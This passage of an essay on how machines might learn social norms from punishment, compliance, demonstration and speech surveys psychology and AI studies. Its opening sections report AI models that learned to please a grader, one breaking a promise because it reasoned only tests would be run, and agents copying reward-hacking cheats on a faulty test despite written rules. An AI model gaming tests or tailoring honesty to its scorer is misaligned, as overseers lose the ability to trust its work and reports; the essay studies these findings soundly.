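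The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled that the company's leaders would consider a broken promise a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average, later copies of the model sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, while their choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than the model's deference to authority in general. However, the trend was weak or uncertain in some tests, and the evidence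 comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

A grader also differs from a community because it is a single authority whose scores directly alter the model, whereas a newcomer to a community can treat other people's reactions as evidence about what they think. The model already understood promises and didn't have to learn that people expect one another to keep them. But the experiment shows a risk in teaching norms by reward and penalty. A machine can learn to satisfy whoever is scoring it, and this will show in its conduct only when the scorer wants something other than what the norm requires.

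### When a group accepts a violation

Groups of AI agents that can see one another's work are somewhat closer to a community. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

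In other versions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated had the rule in writing, but often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted.

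Like the learner that assumes strict enforcement, these agents gave far too much weight to one unpunished violation. Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, so that acceptance meant very little. This cut cheating from 86 to 44 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

Most of the agents copied a cheat that was labelled "rejected" in the record, which should have discouraged them if they had simply treated sanctions as the norm. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent copied the cheat, compared with 96 per cent without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

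Vaid suggests that the record may have given the agents a method as well as permission. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and the cheating example showed them code that passed. This points to a general problem with sanction data, because a record of what people punished also shows how to do it. But the method can't be the whole explanation, since agents copied identical code more often when it was labelled "accepted". A single sentence saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests also led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had seen no example.

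Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a model can be shown this evidence and still follow the stated rule.

The experiments resemble social learning in that agents observed what their peers did and what happened to them. But the instructions supplied the rule and a test supplied the labels, so neither came from the group. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. A warning from an honest teammate is more like an ordinary social sanction. After such a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record already showed it as accepted.

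## What other evidence could tell a norm from a threat?

A machine that learns only from punishments can't tell whether the politician is enforcing a norm or taking personal revenge, and it can't detect the buyers' norm against accepting lunch. People who join a community have more evidence. They notice what others turn down, learn from what others show them, consider why one person punished another, and listen to the reasons people give.

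### Turning down a temptation

Suppose a machine starts work alongside the buyers who decline suppliers' lunches, and sees them refuse ten invitations in a row. At similar firms without such a norm, buyers accept 60 per cent of these invitations. Without a norm here, the chance of ten refusals would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. If there is a norm and buyers follow it 95 per cent of the time, the chance of ten refusals is about 60 per cent. If the machine began with even odds, it should now be almost certain that something restrains the buyers, even though nobody has punished anyone.

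Evidence of this kind helps with norms that people rarely enforce and with norms that they uphold through guilt, but the machine has to know how tempting the option is. If buyers elsewhere accept only 10 per cent of invitations, ten refusals in a row would happen 35 per cent of the time without a norm, so they are weak evidence of one. For the same reason, the machine can infer very little about the taboo on cannibalism from seeing its neighbours eat other things. The refusals also have to be independent. If all ten invitations were for a Thursday, when the buyers have a meeting, the meeting alone could explain every refusal.

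Even a correct calculation doesn't show what restrains the buyers, because fear of dismissal would produce the same ten refusals as guilt. The shopkeepers who pay the gang every Friday also resist a temptation, since each would rather keep the £50. Their compliance can't show whether they accept the tariff or only fear the gang.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn norms from compliance and violations. Four agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. No agent punishes another. Three of them already follow five norms. One norm forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. The fourth agent, a newcomer, considers 68 possible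 norms. It assumes that the others want apples but also share some set of norms, and works out how likely their latest moves would be if each candidate norm were in force. If an agent walks past a neighbour's apples, the norm against taking them becomes more probable, because an agent that cared only about apples would probably have taken them.

The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error have needed millions. On average it found 83 per cent of the five real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real, so it held roughly four correct beliefs and nine false ones. Some of the false ones overlapped with a real norm, for example by setting a different pollution threshold. Others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent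 dirty, and some newcomers concluded that moving then was against the rules.

Newcomers also missed a real duty because it was hard to perform. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they often failed because they had to chase the cleaner across the map. After 300 steps, the newcomer put the probability of this norm at only about 40 per cent. People often keep a duty in force even when it is hard to perform, as when a debtor who can't find his creditor still owes the money.

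Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents a built-in penalty, similar to guilt, for breaking any norm they believe in. The newcomer can therefore explain the others' self-denial only by a norm they share. On the racket's street, it would conclude that shopkeepers have an obligation to pay the gang. Groups made up entirely of learners also converged on shared norms, many of them useless, by watching one another try them out. If many machines learned this way, they could create norms that no person wanted.

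### Learning from a demonstration

Children can learn a rule without seeing anyone punished for breaking it. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had an experimenter show two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it wasn't a mistake. *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* reports that three-year-olds, and to some extent two-year-olds, used normative language to protest against the mistakes.

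Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) describe the children's understanding as "agent-neutral", meaning that they apply the rule to everyone, not only themselves. People usually don't treat a threat this way. A robbery victim who has handed over her wallet doesn't object when the next passer-by keeps his. A learner could therefore check whether the people who comply with a demand also hold others to it. This check fails on the street where the gang burns whole rows of shops, because the shopkeepers scold late payers to protect themselves.

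In many such experiments, adults gave the children hints, such as saying "this is the way it goes". Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) left out these hints in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, and the children still treated the new actions as something one could do rightly or wrongly. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* that three-year-olds inferred a norm even when the adult had neither said nor done anything to suggest one. The children then enforced the norm when someone else broke it.

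A single action is weak evidence of a norm, so children who reason like this will often be wrong, much as language models are when they copy quirks. The mistake probably does a child little harm, since adults can tell her that she may do it differently, but it could do more harm in a machine that also enforces norms. If the machine reprimands people for breaking a rule it has wrongly inferred, its reprimands become sanction data for the next learner.

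It is also debatable whether the children in the game experiments were enforcing social norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies of games provide limited evidence about how children come to understand them. Someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess properly, but hasn't necessarily wronged anybody. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much protests can show about how young children understand norms. A child might protest because the puppet is spoiling a game she enjoys. The control condition doesn't rule this out, although it does show that she doesn't simply dislike the puppet's action.

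### Why did the punisher punish?

Punishment is better evidence if the learner considers why the punisher did it. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 100 American adults stories about invented societies. In each story, an authority catches someone doing something and punishes them harshly, mildly or not at all. Some stories left out whether the act was wrong but described the authority's motives. When the authority cared about justice, participants rated punished acts 1.7 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than unpunished ones. The difference was 0.8 points when the authority didn't particularly care about justice.

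Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment: A cognitive model*, repeated the comparison with 358 people and found differences of 1.3 and 0.7 points. In both studies, readers learned about half as much from an unjust authority's punishment.

Radkani and her co-authors explain these judgements with a model in which observers assume that an authority weighs three things: what it gains or loses by punishing, how much it wants to hurt or protect the target, and whether the punishment is proportionate to the offence. Observers then infer from the punishment both how wrong the act was and what the authority's motives were, at the same time.

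A simplified example shows how the two conclusions depend on each other. Suppose a just authority punishes 90 per cent of wrong acts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, while a selfish authority punishes 80 per cent of both. An observer initially thinks that a particular act is equally likely to be wrong or harmless, and that the authority is equally likely to be just or selfish. When she sees the authority punish the act, her confidence that the act is wrong rises from 50 to 65 per cent, and her confidence that the authority is just falls from 50 to 38 per cent. She would now be 90 per cent confident that the act was wrong if she had been sure that the authority was just, but she would have learned nothing about the act if she had been sure that the authority was selfish.

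Everyone knows that the gunman wants money, so his threat is no evidence that keeping one's wallet is wrong. The politician's motives are less obvious, but the purchasing agent can look at whom else the politician punishes. In an experiment with 535 people, Radkani and colleagues found that readers learned more about an act's wrongness when the authority punished an ally or let a competitor off, at least when the story left it unclear whether the authority cared about justice. The agent should check what happens to shops that buy from the politician's supporters. If they also lose their permits when a supplier mistreats its workers, the politician is probably enforcing a rule about the treatment of workers.

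It also seems sensible to give less weight to punishments that profit the punisher, but the experiments don't establish that people do this. In another study, 361 readers thought an authority was more selfish if it gained by punishing, but their view of the punished act stayed the same. However, the stories had already said whether the act was harmful, so the readers had little left to learn about it.

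Seeing more punishments may not correct a false belief about the punisher. Radkani and colleagues told one group that an act was harmful and another that it was harmless, then described to both an authority harshly punishing it on four consecutive days. The groups' final ratings of the act's wrongness were two points apart, and they also disagreed about whether the authority cared about justice. A machine that started with the wrong idea about the politician could likewise stay wrong, however many permit records it read.

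Punishment can also change the opinions a learner is trying to discover. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) found that information about punishment can influence how people judge the punished act. If shoppers saw the gang punish late payers for long enough, some might come to think that paying late was wrong. A survey would then correctly measure some disapproval that the threat had helped to produce.

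### Punishment as a message

People also punish to tell others what is right and wrong. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. After each step, a participant could respond with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. If a trainer rewards every step towards the house, a dog that only wants treats can keep walking back and forth along the path and never go in. Yet 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that a dog could exploit in this kind of way. They apparently meant their responses as signs for "right" and "wrong", and expected the dog to understand them.

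However, the same response could mean different things. Fifteen trainers mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. "Good dog" therefore meant "that is what you should do" from some trainers and "you are allowed to do that" from others. A machine that learns from approval faces the same ambiguity, and if it mistakes permission for a requirement, it will overestimate how strict the community is.

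According to *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people expect a punishment that does the offender no harm to work as well as a harmful one, so long as it communicates something. This suggests that we can tell a norm from a threat by checking whether the response still works without the harm. If the robber puts his gun away, he can only tell his victim that he wants her money, and she walks off. A tut from a blocked passenger on the escalator does almost no harm to the person in the way, but he usually moves aside. The test can mislead when a harmless signal warns of harm to come. The gang's collector may only have to raise an eyebrow, because everyone on the street knows what will happen if they refuse him.

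### What people say

People can state their reasons, which their conduct often leaves unclear. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of someone who puts a career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They argue that AI systems should represent why people value things, because a list of preferences contains only what people choose.

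What people tell newcomers is most useful as evidence in cases involving threats. A shopkeeper who only fears the gang will warn a newcomer that it burns shops that don't pay, while one who accepts the tariff may tell him that paying is fair. Unforced apologies and excuses are also useful evidence because they can show whether someone accepts a rule or only fears the penalty.

What people say can also reveal guilt, which sanction data can't record. A buyer might tell a colleague that she felt like a cheat after a supplier paid for her lunch. Suppose that buyers who feel guilty confess to one secret lunch in 20, and buyers who fear only the penalty confess to one in 1,000. A confession would then make the odds that the buyer feels guilty 50 times higher. If her colleague is shocked, or assures her that anyone might have made the same mistake, they probably share a norm. If he can't see why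 she is telling him, her rule may be a private one, like a diet.

What people say can mislead a learner about their norms. Frightened tenants may praise a landlord they resent, and students may misreport what other students think because they have misjudged one another's views. People also recite rules they don't much mind anyone breaking, and leave the most familiar rules unsaid. For example, a Londoner may queue every day for a year without telling anyone that people should queue.

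Rulings by institutions can settle questions that remain open after listening to what people say. The firm's ethics officer can decide whether a cup of coffee counts as lunch, so a machine can ask her instead of accepting one to find out. But the gang also issues rulings, for instance that corner shops must pay £80. To tell the two apart, the machine should look at how people treat a decision that goes against them. If buyers cite the officer's rulings to one another, and accept them when nobody is checking, they recognise her authority. An official ruling can still differ from the social norm, as the ban on jaywalking often does.

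### What language models already know

Language models are trained on much of this evidence, including advice columns, apologies, court judgments and arguments about queue-jumping, so they can identify a familiar norm without observing any punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models to supply a learner's starting beliefs about norms. A model trained on the rules of thousands of forums might assign a 90 per cent probability that a new one bans advertising. If the model also took into account that moderators remove only one violation in ten, observing three advertisements stay up would lower that probability only to 87 per cent.

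Edelman and colleagues think that values stored as plain text are a poor guide to new situations, because the text can leave out how a rule relates to its justification. One of their examples is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. A moderator that understood why people object to slurs could treat these cases differently. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the more structured models they favour are still mostly theoretical.

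A model can't learn from general reading about a norm that exists in only one place or began last week. Li and colleagues describe a new member of staff in a care home, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when people may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. They expect conduct and sanctions together to provide evidence of the norms in such places. Sanctions show directly what the community treats as forbidden, and conduct narrows down the possible norms, although the models they tested made little use of it.

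Wynn and colleagues gave their newcomers additional components that combined several kinds of evidence. One compared the established members' messages with the newcomer's messages that had met with "No response," looking for features that the accepted messages had and the rejected ones lacked. Another kept a running estimate of what each member believed the norm was and how that member enforced it. Newcomers with either component still copied habits that nobody enforced, so having more kinds of evidence isn't enough if the learner can't tell what each kind shows.

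The newcomer in the café could only move or wait, but a care robot could simply ask people about the rules. If a nurse told it not to cross the common room after lunch because a resident sleeps there, it would learn the rule and the reason together. It could then work out that it should also stay quiet, and that it may cross the room on days when the resident is away.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

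Some kinds of evidence separate acceptance from fear much better than others. The table uses invented figures for a machine trying to determine whether the shopkeepers accept the gang's tariff.

| What the machine observes | Chance if shopkeepers accept the tariff | Chance if they only fear the gang | Effect on the odds of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shop pays for a year | 90% | 90% | None |
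| The gang punishes the next shop that doesn't pay | 80% | 80% | None |
| A shopkeeper tells a friend that paying is only fair | 30% | 10% | Multiplied by 3 |
| Most shops try to pay after the police arrest the gang | 50% | 5% | Multiplied by 10 |

On these figures, a private remark is more informative than a year of payments and punishments. But remarks are the easiest evidence to fake, which is the best argument for continuing to rely on sanctions. Suppose a competitor wants purchasing agents to believe that the town disapproves of a supplier. He can post a thousand complaints under invented names in an afternoon, but to produce a real boycott he would have to persuade a thousand customers to give up something they wanted. Similarly, someone who risks a quarrel by confronting an offender probably does mind the offence.

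This argument applies only when punishers must give something up to punish. Ye and Steinhardt's agents, for example, could file false reports while giving up little. Punishers may also consider what observers will infer about their motives, as people do in Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*. A politician who knew that agents were studying his decisions could take a permit away from one of his own supporters to look impartial.

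People who make sacrifices to punish others aren't necessarily upholding a norm either. The gang spends money on petrol and risks prison when it sets fire to a shop, which shows that it badly wants the shopkeepers to pay but not that they owe it money. Resisting temptation can take as much sacrifice as punishing someone. The nephew who burned his aunt's letters gave up £500 when nobody was watching, so he probably wasn't trying to impress anyone. A learner should therefore give most weight to sacrifices by people who gain nothing else from them, whether they are punishing someone or keeping a promise.
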